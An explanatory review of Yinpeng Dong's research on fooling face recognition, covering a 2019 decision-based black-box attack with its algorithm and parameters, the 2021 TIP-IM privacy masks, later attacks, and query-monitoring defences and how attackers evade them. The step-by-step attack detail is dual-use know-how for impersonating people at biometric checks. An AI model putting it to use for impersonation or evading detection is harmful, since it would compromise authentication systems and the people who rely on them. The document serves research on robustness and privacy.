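# Yinpeng Dong's adversarial attacks on face recognition and adversarial privacy masks

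## How face recognition can be fooled, and why researchers try

Yinpeng Dong is an assistant professor in the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the university's page *Yinpeng DONG*, Dong completed a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua under Jun Zhu in 2022, took up the current post in February 2025, and lists machine learning and AI safety as the main research interests.

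Two papers by Dong, Zhu and others concern the same weakness in face recognition. Small, deliberate changes to a photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a recognition system give the wrong identity. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to attack systems that reveal only their final answers. Dong did most of that work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab. According to an older Tsinghua University page, the internship ran from July to September 2018. In *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) used the weakness to hide people's identities in the photographs they share online. They presented the paper at a computer vision conference in 2021.

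### From a photograph to a decision

A face recognition system turns each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and compares the vectors rather than the photographs' pixels. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which a camera takes the picture, a pre-processing step cleans and aligns the face, and a neural network produces the vector. The model in *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) takes faces cropped to 112 by 112 pixels and reduces each to 512 numbers. Training moves the vectors of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people farther apart, so the closeness of two vectors can be used to measure how similar two faces are.

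Many models scale every vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The squared distance between them equals 2 − 2 × cosine and runs from 0 to 4, so both measures rank pairs of vectors by similarity in the same order. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of face recognition models that Dong co-wrote, uses this relation to convert thresholds from one scale to the other.

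Face recognition systems use these comparisons for verification and identification. Face verification decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. The system declares a match if the similarity passes a fixed threshold. Face identification finds which person in a labelled collection, called the gallery, appears in a given photograph, called the probe. The system returns the gallery face whose vector is nearest to the probe's.

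A small example with invented numbers shows both verification and identification. Suppose vectors have three entries instead of 512, and a gallery holds person A at (0.8, 0.6, 0), person B at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and person C at (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new photograph of A produces the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.96 with A's stored vector, 0.48 with B's and 0.36 with C's. If the threshold is 0.7, verification against A succeeds and verification against B fails. Identification returns A.

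Real thresholds are looser than this one. Yang and colleagues found that the best threshold for a public copy of ArcFace, on a standard set of face photographs, was a squared distance of 1.432, or a cosine of about 0.28. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.28 already marks an unusual likeness. With that threshold, the model's accuracy on the standard verification test was 99.5%.

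In identification, someone who walks past a camera may not be in the gallery. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) points out that most identification research had assumed everyone was, while real systems must be able to reject unknown faces. Dong and colleagues made the same assumption in their identification tests. Every probe had a match in the gallery and the system always returned the nearest face, so a person who escaped recognition was identified as someone else.

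### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Many kinds of neural networks have this weakness, and researchers have offered several explanations. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) relays the explanation that each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

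A colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values. Suppose a single unit in a network gives them all weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises the unit's output, the output rises by 376 times the size of one weight. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the output typically changes by about 2 times the size of one weight. A real network is far more complicated than one unit, but this difference suggests why random noise rarely fools it while a directed change of the same size can.

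Attackers of face recognition want one of two results. In dodging, they change a face image so that the system fails to recognise the person. In impersonation, they change it so that the system takes the person for a chosen other person. The invented gallery above shows how these differ:

| Photograph of A | Feature vector | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
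| Altered, version 1 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.48 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Altered, version 2 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Version 1 dodges verification because its score of 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.7. It does not dodge identification, because A is still the nearest person in the gallery. Version 2 passes for B in both tasks. Impersonation is generally harder than dodging, as Yang and colleagues note, because the altered vector has to land in one particular region rather than anywhere outside the original one.

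A face recognition model maps an image x to a feature vector f(x). To dodge verification against a stored photograph r, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes ‖f(x′) − f(r)‖² while keeping the size of the pixel change, ‖x′ − x‖, below a small limit. To impersonate someone, the attacker uses a photograph of the target as r and minimizes the same quantity.

### What the attacker can see

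The method for finding x′ depends on the attacker's access to the system. An attacker with white-box access has the network and its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows how quickly and in which direction the output would change as each pixel changes. The attacker changes the image by a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

In the best-known early attack on face recognition, Sharif and colleagues computed colours for a pair of spectacle frames, printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera. When they tried to avoid recognition, the networks failed to identify them in at least 80% of the photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames to reach that rate against one of the networks. The success of impersonation depended heavily on the target.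 One researcher passed for the actor Milla Jovovich in about 88% of photographs, while another passed for Clive Owen in only 16%. All the tests took place indoors, with the wearers at a fixed distance from the camera.

They chose spectacles because an attack on the whole face would not have survived printing. When they altered every pixel of the face digitally, they needed an average change of only 1.7 per pixel, but printing and scanning an image introduced an average error of 22.9, enough to overwhelm that change. Both of Dong's papers alter image files, so their results apply directly where someone can upload a file, and much less to a person standing in front of a camera.

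Outsiders seldom have the network. Black-box attacks do without it, and Dong and colleagues sort them by what the attacker uses instead:

- In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, one that the attacker does hold, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. This requires no contact with the target.
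- In a score-based attack, the attacker sends queries to the target and gets back a number, such as a probability. By changing the image a little and watching the number move, the attacker can estimate the gradient from outside.
- In a decision-based attack, the target returns only its final answer: "same person" or "different person", or a name. Most small changes leave that answer as it was, so the attacker has no slope to follow.

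The 2019 paper studies the decision-based case, which Dong and colleagues consider the most realistic because, they write, most deployed systems return only a decision. But a person who posts a photo doesn't know which systems strangers will run on it and can't query them. Yang and colleagues therefore call attacks that need a huge number of queries impractical for this purpose, citing Dong's own 2019 method as an example, and their masks rely instead on transfer from one model to another.

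In the 2019 paper, Dong and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to attack face recognition in the decision-based setting. On the paper's poster, they call themselves the first to study such attacks "in the black-box setting", which is too broad because Sharif and colleagues had already attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned its three likeliest names with confidence scores. Sharif and colleagues simulated four impersonations with digital glasses, and all four succeeded after an average of between 25 and 134 queries, though the service only had to tell ten people apart. Their attack was score-based, so the narrower claim in Dong's paper still holds.

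### The photographs and the models

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, contains 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people and has long been the standard test for verification. By the mid-2010s it had become too easy. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues (2016) showed in *The MegaFace Benchmark* that the leading programs all scored above 95% when finding a face among about ten others, and that their scores fell as the number of other faces rose towards a million. MegaFace, the collection they built for this test, holds a million photographs of more than 690,000 people, according to the 2015 version of the paper. The pictures came from Flickr, where users had posted them under Creative Commons licences.

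Dong and colleagues used only small samples of both. From each collection they drew 500 pairs showing the same person, for dodging, and 500 pairs showing different people, for impersonation. For identification they made a gallery with one photograph of each of 500 people and a probe set with a second photograph of each. They kept only images that all three models under attack recognised correctly, so every failure is due to the attack. The small samples leave out what made MegaFace difficult, its large gallery. In a gallery of a million, a dodger could be mistaken for many more similar faces, and an impersonator would have to match the target more closely than many more other people. Sharif and colleagues suspected an effect of this kind when digital impersonation succeeded in every attempt against their networks with 10 and 143 people, but in 92% against one with 2,622.

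The three models, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, were among the most accurate that researchers could download. They differ mainly in how they were trained. During training, the network has to assign each photograph to the right person among thousands. Each person has a reference direction, roughly the centre of that person's photographs, and the score for the right person is the cosine of the angle between the photograph's vector and that direction. All three methods deliberately lower this score, so the network has to bring each person's photographs closer to their centre. SphereFace (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the angle, CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine, and ArcFace adds a constant to the angle. With the settings that Deng and colleagues found best, a photograph 30 degrees from its centre, which would otherwise score 0.87, scores 0.76 under SphereFace and 0.52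 under either of the others. After training, the reference directions are discarded, leaving only the part of the network that produces feature vectors.

Yang and colleagues tested ArcFace and CosFace in *RobFR* and found that they were not substantially harder to fool, despite their accuracy and this extra separation between people.

### Two reasons for doing it

Dong and colleagues say they attack face recognition models mainly to "identify the vulnerability of the models before they are deployed", as the abstract of their 2019 paper puts it. They argue that systems used for purposes such as payment, access to public places and the identification of criminals should be tested against realistic attacks before they go into service. The results can also help make models more robust. On this view, impersonation is the main danger because it could let someone pass a face check as another person.

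The other reason is privacy, which Dong and colleagues mention in one sentence of the same paper, writing that dodging could "protect personal privacy against excessive surveillance". Sharif and colleagues had already written, in almost the same words, that harmless people might dodge for this purpose. They added that someone who wants privacy may not want the blame for anything to fall on a stranger whose name the system returns instead. Dong and colleagues gave privacy more room on their poster, where they labelled dodging as a way to protect privacy and impersonation as a way to evade face authentication. They ended the poster by recommending the attack both for protecting privacy and for evaluating robustness.

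The privacy argument is weak as the 2019 paper frames it. Surveillance images belong to whoever runs the cameras, so the people in them cannot edit the files, and they can hardly send thousands of queries to the system that will examine them. The argument fits better in the case Yang and colleagues address, where a third party collects photographs from social media and identifies the people in them without permission, because the owner of a photograph can alter it before posting. Yang and colleagues wanted the altered picture to look the same to friends but defeat "unauthorized face recognition systems".

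The two aims conflict because a company that repairs a flaw revealed by an attack makes its system more secure, but may also expose everyone who relied on that flaw to stay hidden. The aims also require different evidence. To show that a system is unsafe, a tester needs one attack that works on it. A person who posts a masked photograph needs the mask to work on any system a stranger might use, including systems that don't exist yet, because the person can't recall copies that others have saved.

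## The 2019 attack that needs only yes-or-no answers

Dong and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a photograph that makes a face recognition system answer wrongly, using only the system's answers. For an original photograph x and an altered version x′, they minimise L(x′), which equals the distance ‖x′ − x‖ if x′ makes the system answer wrongly and infinity if it does not.

With only yes-or-no answers, the attacker has no gradient to follow. L is infinite for the original photograph and, because random noise rarely fools a network, for nearly every randomly altered copy. An attacker who started from the original therefore could not tell a promising change from a useless one.

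The search starts from an image that already fools the system and works back towards the original. To dodge recognition, the attacker can start with random noise, which does not match the person's stored photograph. To impersonate someone, the attacker starts with a photograph of that person. Every later image still fools the system, so more queries only bring the image closer to the original. Dong and colleagues therefore compare attacks by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, rather than by success rate.

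### One round of the search

The method adapts an evolution strategy, a form of optimisation by trial and error. The attacker holds one current image, makes one random variation of it and keeps the better of the two. Each round uses one query:

1. The attacker draws random noise on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 cells with three colours, which makes 6,075 numbers. Each number comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and its own variance. A common factor σ, equal to 1% of the current distance from the original, scales them all, so the steps shrink as the search closes in.
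2. The attacker keeps about 304 of these numbers, one in twenty, and sets the rest to zero. Numbers with a larger variance have a better chance of staying.
3. The attacker enlarges the grid to the full 112 by 112 pixels, blending neighbouring cells to fill the gaps. The noise now covers all 37,632 values of the photograph.
4. The attacker adds a pull towards the original, μ(x − x′), which moves every pixel a fraction μ of the way back.
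5. The attacker sends the new image to the system. If it still fools the system and lies closer to the original, it becomes the current image. Otherwise the attacker discards it.
6. After a success, the attacker updates the variances, so that later noise favours the parts of the image where earlier changes worked.

The update in step 6 uses a running record p of successful steps. With z for the noise on the coarse grid and cᵢ for the variance of its i-th number, the rules are:

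p ← 0.99 p + 0.141 z/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ²

Successful steps in the same direction add up in p, while those in opposite directions cancel. A number that successful steps keep changing in the same direction therefore gains variance relative to the others. The standard version of this strategy also tracks how every pair of numbers varies together, which would take a matrix of about 37 million entries. Dong and colleagues keep only its diagonal, the 6,075 separate variances.

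### Why random noise needs a pull

Without the pull in step 4, the search would hardly ever move. Dong and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that unbiased noise across all n pixel values gives a better image:

P(success) ≤ 4 λmax ‖x′ − x‖² / (σ² λmin² n²)

Here λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest variances. If all variances equal 1 and σ is 1% of the distance, the limit is 40,000/n². For n = 37,632, that is about 1 in 35,000.

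In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to the line back to the original. At this value of σ, a random step across all the pixel values is nearly twice as long as the remaining distance. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new image is about 2.2 times as far from the original as the old one.

Dong and colleagues conclude that one success takes on the order of n² samples. Strictly, this is a minimum, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the chance of success, and the true chance can be far lower. Their proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance but is very loose for a Gaussian. In the example above, a success requires a Gaussian variable to fall 188 standard deviations below its mean, which in practice never happens. The case for the pull is therefore stronger than the theorem alone shows.

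If the strength of the pull, μ, is too large, the image jumps back into the region where the system answers correctly, and the query is wasted. If μ is too small, nearly every query succeeds but makes almost no progress. Dong and colleagues use an old rule of thumb from evolution strategies, which aims for one success in five queries. They repeatedly multiply μ by exp(p − 1/5), where p is now the share of recent queries that succeeded. μ grows by 35% if half of them succeeded and shrinks by 18% if none did.

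### Results on open models

Dong and colleagues attacked SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace with up to 100,000 queries per photograph, using the 500 pairs they had drawn for each kind of attack. They compared their method with three others:

- The boundary attack takes a random walk along the border between right and wrong answers.
- The optimisation-based attack chooses a direction from the original photograph, measures how far away the border lies by repeated halving, and then adjusts the direction.
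- NES-LO estimates the model's hidden probabilities from many yes-or-no answers, and then estimates a gradient from those. It needs more than 1,000 queries for a single update.

The square root of the MSE, multiplied by 255, gives the typical change on the scale of 0 to 255 that ordinary image files use for brightness. For dodging verification by ArcFace on the LFW photographs, the typical changes were:

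| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary (Dong and colleagues) | 13 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Optimisation-based | 31 | 19 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Boundary | 40 | 32 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| NES-LO | 95 | 50 | 39 | 31 |

At 5,000 queries, the evolutionary attack had an MSE of 0.00015, while the next best method's was 0.0054, or 36 times as large. At 100,000 queries it was only slightly ahead of the boundary attack, with 0.000016 against 0.000023. On faces, then, the evolutionary attack mainly saves queries. After 1,000 queries it came about as close to the original as the optimisation-based attack did after 10,000. The advantage lasted longer on ImageNet, which contains photographs of ordinary objects. When the attacker had to make a network called Inception v3 give one chosen wrong label, the boundary attack's MSE was still 20 times the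 evolutionary attack's after 100,000 queries.

Impersonation was no harder than dodging in the verification tests. On ArcFace at 5,000 queries, impersonation had an MSE of 0.00012, slightly lower than dodging. Impersonation was harder in identification, where the altered photograph had to match one randomly chosen person better than the other 499 in the gallery. It needed an MSE of 0.00025, compared with 0.00016 for dodging.

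Dong and colleagues write that 2,000 queries are enough to produce a change people cannot see, but they base this on example pictures and did not test it with viewers. The claim is plausible for longer searches, because after 100,000 queries even the most heavily altered LFW photograph in the verification tests had an MSE of about 0.00011, a typical change of less than 3 levels out of 255.

Reviewers of the paper objected that the impersonation attack had started from the same photograph the system held on file, which a real attacker might not have. Dong and colleagues repeated the test from a different photograph of the same target and ended with almost the same MSE after 100,000 queries.

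They also compared their attack on CosFace with PGD, a standard white-box attack. For dodging, PGD needed a larger change, with an MSE of 0.000017 against 0.000011 for their attack. But PGD is designed to cause a wrong answer within a fixed limit on the change, so Dong and colleagues had to search for the smallest limit that worked. A white-box method that minimises the change directly would be harder to beat, so the result does not show that yes-or-no answers are more useful than full access.

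### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each part contributes, Dong and colleagues removed some of them and ran the attack with 10,000 queries. These are the MSEs for dodging ArcFace:

| Version | MSE |
|---|---|
| Full-size noise with equal, fixed variances | 0.00042 |
| With variances that adapt | 0.00038 |
| With adapting variances and a random choice of values, all equally likely | 0.00030 |
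| With adapting variances and a choice that favours larger variances | 0.00026 |
| Complete attack, with the coarse grid | 0.000052 |

The coarse grid made the largest difference, reducing the MSE by a factor of five. Adapting the variances, the basis for the method's claim to model the "local geometry" of the search, reduced the MSE by only about 10% on its own, though it also helped in choosing which values to change. Even the simplest version reached a lower MSE than the boundary attack, which was at 0.0015 at this point.

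Dong and colleagues tried grids from 15 by 15 cells up to the full 112 by 112. Coarser grids made faster progress at first, but the coarsest left a relatively large change that further queries could not remove, so they chose 45 by 45 as a compromise.

### The test on Tencent's service

Dong and colleagues then attacked a commercial face verification service on Tencent's AI Open Platform. They took ten pairs of LFW photographs, each showing two different people, and tried to alter one photograph in each pair so that the service would accept it as the other person, using at most 10,000 queries per pair. The evolutionary attack reached an average MSE of 0.00254, compared with 0.0163 for the boundary attack and 0.0171 for the optimisation-based attack, while NES-LO found no image that the service accepted.

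These figures correspond to a typical change of about 13 levels out of 255 for the evolutionary attack and about 33 for the other two. The same number of queries on ArcFace had produced an MSE of 0.000039, or 1.6 levels. The Tencent service was much harder to fool with small changes, and its result after 10,000 queries was close to ArcFace's after 1,000. Dong and colleagues claim only that their pictures look more like the originals than those of the rival methods.

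The test is also less realistic than it appears. The service returned a similarity score, which Dong and colleagues converted to a yes-or-no answer by counting any score above 90 as a match. A real attacker would have seen the scores and could have run a score-based attack, which uses more information. A company using the service might also have chosen a different threshold, and a stricter one would probably have required larger changes.

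Three co-authors worked at Tencent AI Lab, where Dong was an intern, so the test was closer to a company testing its own product than to an attack by strangers. Dong and colleagues do not report whether the service limited the number of queries or what the queries cost. They tested only ten pairs and give no figures for the individual results, so the test shows that the search can work on a commercial system, but not how often it would.

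### Later attacks with fewer queries

Two years later, the evolutionary attack was still a strong method for faces. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) compared it on ArcFace with two newer attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, by counting the queries each needed to reduce the typical change to about 2.6 levels. For dodging, the evolutionary attack needed 6,445 queries on average, compared with 7,769 for HopSkipJump and 8,460 for Sign-OPT.

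Byun and colleagues later improved the 2019 attack with a strategy called GADA. They noticed that the attack uses queries on the background, which matters little for recognising a face, and that it starts afresh with each photograph. GADA confines the changes to the face and, for dodging, reuses changes that worked on earlier photographs. It reduced the average number of queries for dodging to 4,275. The average for impersonation fell less, from 7,323 to 6,277.

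Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined queries with surrogate models in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. Their attack gets possible directions from the surrogates and uses the target's answers to decide how much to rely on them. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, so that each step also draws on the direction of earlier ones. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a network called Inception-v4. After 10,000 queries, the typical change was about 5.3 levels with the 2019 attack and about 1.5 with the best version of their own.

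This comparison overstates the progress, because Xu and colleagues ran the 2019 attack without its coarse grid, the part that had helped it most. Their own method reached 4.6 levels without a reduced search space or surrogates, only a little better than the 2019 attack, and 1.9 with a reduced search space. These tests also used pictures of objects, so they do not show how large the gain would be on faces.

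The latest work aims to use far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, point out that most earlier attacks begin in a random direction, which is a poor start when the attacker can send fewer than 100 queries. They use the photograph's statistics to choose a better direction before sending any queries.

### Watching for repeated queries

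Thousands of nearly identical pictures in a row are a warning sign of an attack. A defence called stateful detection stores recent queries, or short fingerprints of them, and raises an alarm when new ones are too similar to them. The operator can then block the account or investigate.

Byun and colleagues tested such a detector on attacks against ArcFace. It cleared its memory after each alarm and needed 50 stored queries to start again, so it could raise at most 200 alarms in 10,000 queries. The 2019 attack set off an average of 188 alarms per photograph, so the detector caught it almost as soon as it could. Byun and colleagues also built a variant of their own attack that the detector never flagged in 100 photographs, but this variant changed the picture more.

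Similarity between queries is weak evidence of an attack, particularly in face recognition, because honest users also submit similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. It adds that an attacker with several accounts can evade a monitor that examines each account separately. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), attackers who know about the monitor can also make each query just different enough from the last to avoid detection. Lowering the similarity needed to trigger an alarm would catch more of these attackers, but it would also flag more honest users.

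Lee and colleagues try to escape this trade-off by checking the order of the model's scores as well as how similar the pictures are. Each query in an attack depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern over time, which Lee and colleagues don't expect in ordinary camera frames. Their detector caught up to 100% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for another recent detector. Even at 6%, if one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, an operator could face about 60 false alarms for each real one.

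Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a monitor that compares fingerprints of parts of each picture, detected none of their attacks. Lee and colleagues also found a way to evade Blacklight, and designed their own detector partly to catch attacks that use it. They tested the detector on several established attacks, including the boundary attack. An attack that used fewer than 100 queries would give any such monitor far fewer pictures to compare.

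### Attacks on devices with cameras

In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), including Dong, tested impersonation by volunteers who wore specially made objects on their faces. The attack, called AT3D, relied on transfer and sent no test queries, so query monitoring cannot catch it. They tried it on two mobile phones and two automated access-control systems, all with checks against fake faces, and did not name the makers. It succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one device, and in 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 on the others. Worn objects can therefore threaten such systems, as can small edits to image files, though ten attempts are too few to rank the last three devices by security.

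## The 2021 masks that hide identity in shared photographs

The 2019 attack cannot hide people's identities in the photographs they post of themselves online, because it requires querying the face recognition system, and they cannot query the systems that strangers may use. A stranger can match a posted photograph against a gallery of identified faces to find the person's name and anything tied to it, such as an address or phone number. The person who posted the photograph doesn't know whose pictures are in that gallery.

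Running the attack on a different system first would probably not help. The attack moves as close to the original photograph as it can without crossing that system's boundary, and another system's boundary is likely to lie elsewhere.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) therefore relied on transfer. In *Towards Privacy Protection by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, the first version of the paper they presented in 2021, they compute a faint pattern, the adversarial identity mask, on a surrogate model, using a method they call TIP-IM (targeted identity-protection iterative method). They consider the older alternatives worse because recognition systems can adapt to blurring and pixelation, and image generators that redraw a face often change how the person looks.

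### Choosing whom the system names instead

Simple dodging may link an unrelated real person to a photograph, because the system returns whoever is nearest. TIP-IM instead steers the match towards a set of target faces. These could be faces of people who have agreed to it or computer-generated faces of no real person, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the social media service could supply them. In their main experiments, they used one picture each of ten people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, as targets.

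The method looks for a masked photograph x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖f(x′) − f(t)‖² − ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² + γ × MMD

Here x is the original photograph, t is a target's picture and f gives the feature vector. The first term draws the masked photograph towards the target, and the second pushes it away from the original. The third penalizes an unnatural look, with a weight γ that the user can set. No pixel value may change by more than 12 levels out of 255.

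In the invented gallery used earlier, the photograph of A had the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the target is person B, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), and γ is zero. Before any change, the squared distance is 1.04 to B and 0 to the original, so the quantity is 1.04. If a mask moves the vector to (0, 0.8, 0.6), the squared distances become 0.08 to B and 0.72 to the original, and the quantity falls to 0.08 − 0.72 = −0.64.

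A mask works in a real search only if the model places the masked photograph closer to some target's picture in the gallery than to any of the owner's pictures there. The owner cannot see the gallery pictures, so the method uses the original photograph in place of the owner's and an internet picture of each target in place of the target's. These substitutes are reasonable because a good model gives similar vectors to different photographs of the same person.

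The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the masked photographs and the originals. A fixed function turns each image into a list of features, and the MMD is the squared distance between the average list for the masked photographs and the average for the originals. Because it compares averages, it needs a batch of pictures, and Yang and colleagues used 50 at a time. Someone with a single photograph would have to add rotated or brightened copies of it, or unrelated pictures.

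### One of the 50 steps

TIP-IM builds the mask in 50 small steps, and at each one it chooses afresh which of the ten targets to move towards:

1. For each target, it computes the gradient of the first two terms on the surrogate model. It then makes a trial copy by moving the pixel values 1.5 levels in the direction that helps, and pulls back any value that has gone more than 12 levels from the original.
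2. It gives each trial copy a score, called the gain.
3. It keeps the target whose trial scored highest.
4. It computes the gradient of the full quantity for that target, including the naturalness penalty, and takes the real step of 1.5 levels under the same limit.

The real step also uses momentum, as in an attack Dong and others had published in 2018, to improve transfer.

The gain of a trial copy x̂ is:

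G = log(1 + max exp(‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖² − ‖f(x̂) − f(t)‖²))

where the maximum runs over all ten targets. The logarithm and exponential don't affect the choice, because they keep the trials in the same order. The rule simply prefers the copy for which the distance from the original, minus the distance to the nearest target, is largest. If one trial ends up 0.5 from the original and 1.2 from its nearest target, and another 0.6 and 1.0, the second wins by −0.4 to −0.7.

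This method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead. For problems in which each addition helps less than the one before, mathematicians have proved that greedy choices achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. Yang and colleagues cite this guarantee but concede that it may not apply to their problem, so their support for the greedy choice comes from experiments. The method also needs more computation, about 550 gradients in all (ten trial gradients and one real one at each step), compared with 50 for a single target.

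### Tests on open models

Yang and colleagues chose 500 people from LFW to protect, using one photograph of each as the probe and putting the rest in the gallery. They added 500 other people and more photographs of the ten targets, which brought the gallery to 1,010 people and more than 6,000 photographs. They computed each mask on one of four surrogate models (CosFace, ArcFace, MobileFace or ResNet50) and tested it on all four, as well as on SphereFace and FaceNet.

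They call this an open-set test because the gallery contains people who are neither owners nor targets. The test is not open-set in the sense of Günther and colleagues, because every owner is in the gallery and the system never rejects a face as unknown.

The system ranks all gallery photographs by their distance from the probe, and Yang and colleagues count success in four ways:

- Targeted Rank-1: the nearest photograph shows one of the ten targets.
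- Targeted Rank-5: at least one of the five nearest shows a target.
- Untargeted Rank-1: the nearest photograph does not show the owner.
- Untargeted Rank-5: none of the five nearest shows the owner.

In the abstract of the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues give a "95%+ protection success rate" against various leading models. Only the white-box results, in which the stranger's model is the surrogate itself, reach that level. For an owner who posts a photograph, the black-box results matter more. These are the results from the first version, with the black-box columns averaged over the five other models:

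| Surrogate | Owner not first, white-box | Owner not first, black-box | Owner not in top five, black-box | Target first, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 96.6% | 67.8% | 56.0% | 35.0% |
| ArcFace | 97.4% | 74.5% | 63.1% | 36.6% |
| MobileFace | 96.6% | 75.6% | 61.8% | 32.1% |
| ResNet50 | 96.8% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 28.4% |

Success rates varied widely between pairs of models. The target identity came first in 69.8% of searches when masks made on ArcFace were tested against MobileFace, but in only 10.8% when masks made on ResNet50 were tested against CosFace. Untargeted Rank-1 success ranged from 54.2% to 89.0%. The 2021 version has somewhat better untargeted figures, from 68.6% to 87.0%, with an average of 80%. The first version gives no error rate for unmasked photographs, so some of its successes may be ordinary recognition errors.

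A stranger who looks through the first few results will often still find the owner. In the first version, Yang and colleagues write that untargeted Rank-5 success averages over 70% on black-box models, but the figures in their table average 61%, so the owner remains in the top five in 39% of searches. In the 2021 version, that share falls to about 31%. *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023) objects that the true identity mostly stays in the top five. This is true for some pairs of models, including when masks are made on CosFace and tested on ArcFace, but not on average.

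### What the choice of target achieves

Yang and colleagues compared TIP-IM with simpler ways of choosing a target. Averaged over the same 20 black-box pairs in the first version, the results were:

| Choice of target | Target first | Owner not first | Owner not in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed target | 9% | 69% | 57% |
| Random choice at each step | 10% | 75% | 64% |
| Average direction of all ten | 13% | 76% | 66% |
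| TIP-IM | 33% | 73% | 61% |

The greedy choice made the system return an approved target about three times as often, but random choice hid the owner slightly better. An owner who only wants to stay hidden therefore gains nothing from the greedy choice, the most elaborate part of the method.

The greedy choice only partly protects bystanders. The owner is no longer the top match in 73% of searches. A target takes the owner's place in 33% of searches, and someone who is neither the owner nor a target does in 40%, which the targets were meant to prevent. A system that rejected distant matches would name fewer bystanders.

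For a target to rank first, it must also be in the stranger's gallery. Yang and colleagues put the targets there for the test, but an owner who knows nothing about the gallery cannot do so. Computer-generated faces are especially unlikely to be in anyone's gallery. With such faces as targets and CosFace as the surrogate, targeted Rank-1 success on the other models fell from 35% to 26%. Untargeted success hardly changed, going from 68% to 65%, so the generated faces hid the owner about as well without using a real person's likeness.

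Targeted Rank-1 success on MegaFace ranged from 2.4% to 60.2% and averaged 26%, compared with an average of 33% on LFW. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to MegaFace's larger gallery. A larger gallery makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so the drop does not mean that the owners were easier to find.

### Measurements by other researchers

Later tests by other researchers found lower success rates, partly because they used a different task. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, tested verification. They computed masks on three models, tested them on a fourth, and compared each masked photograph with its unmasked original. A mask succeeded if the similarity fell below a threshold that about 1% of pairs of different people would pass. With the same limit of 12 levels, TIP-IM succeeded in 42.9% of cases.

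This is a stricter test than untargeted Rank-1 because the system must fail to match a photograph with an almost identical copy. Untargeted Rank-1 only requires the mask to bring someone else nearer than the owner.

The result depended heavily on how the image was prepared for the model. TIP-IM computes its mask on an aligned and cropped face, the input most working systems use, and pastes it back into the photograph. When Parlayıcı and colleagues instead shrank the whole photograph to the model's input size, the mask's pixels blended differently and success fell to 17.8%. They examined thirteen methods for protecting photographs, and TIP-IM was the only one whose creators had tested it with detection and alignment. Comparisons on whole photographs therefore make TIP-IM look weaker relative to the other methods than it would be in use.

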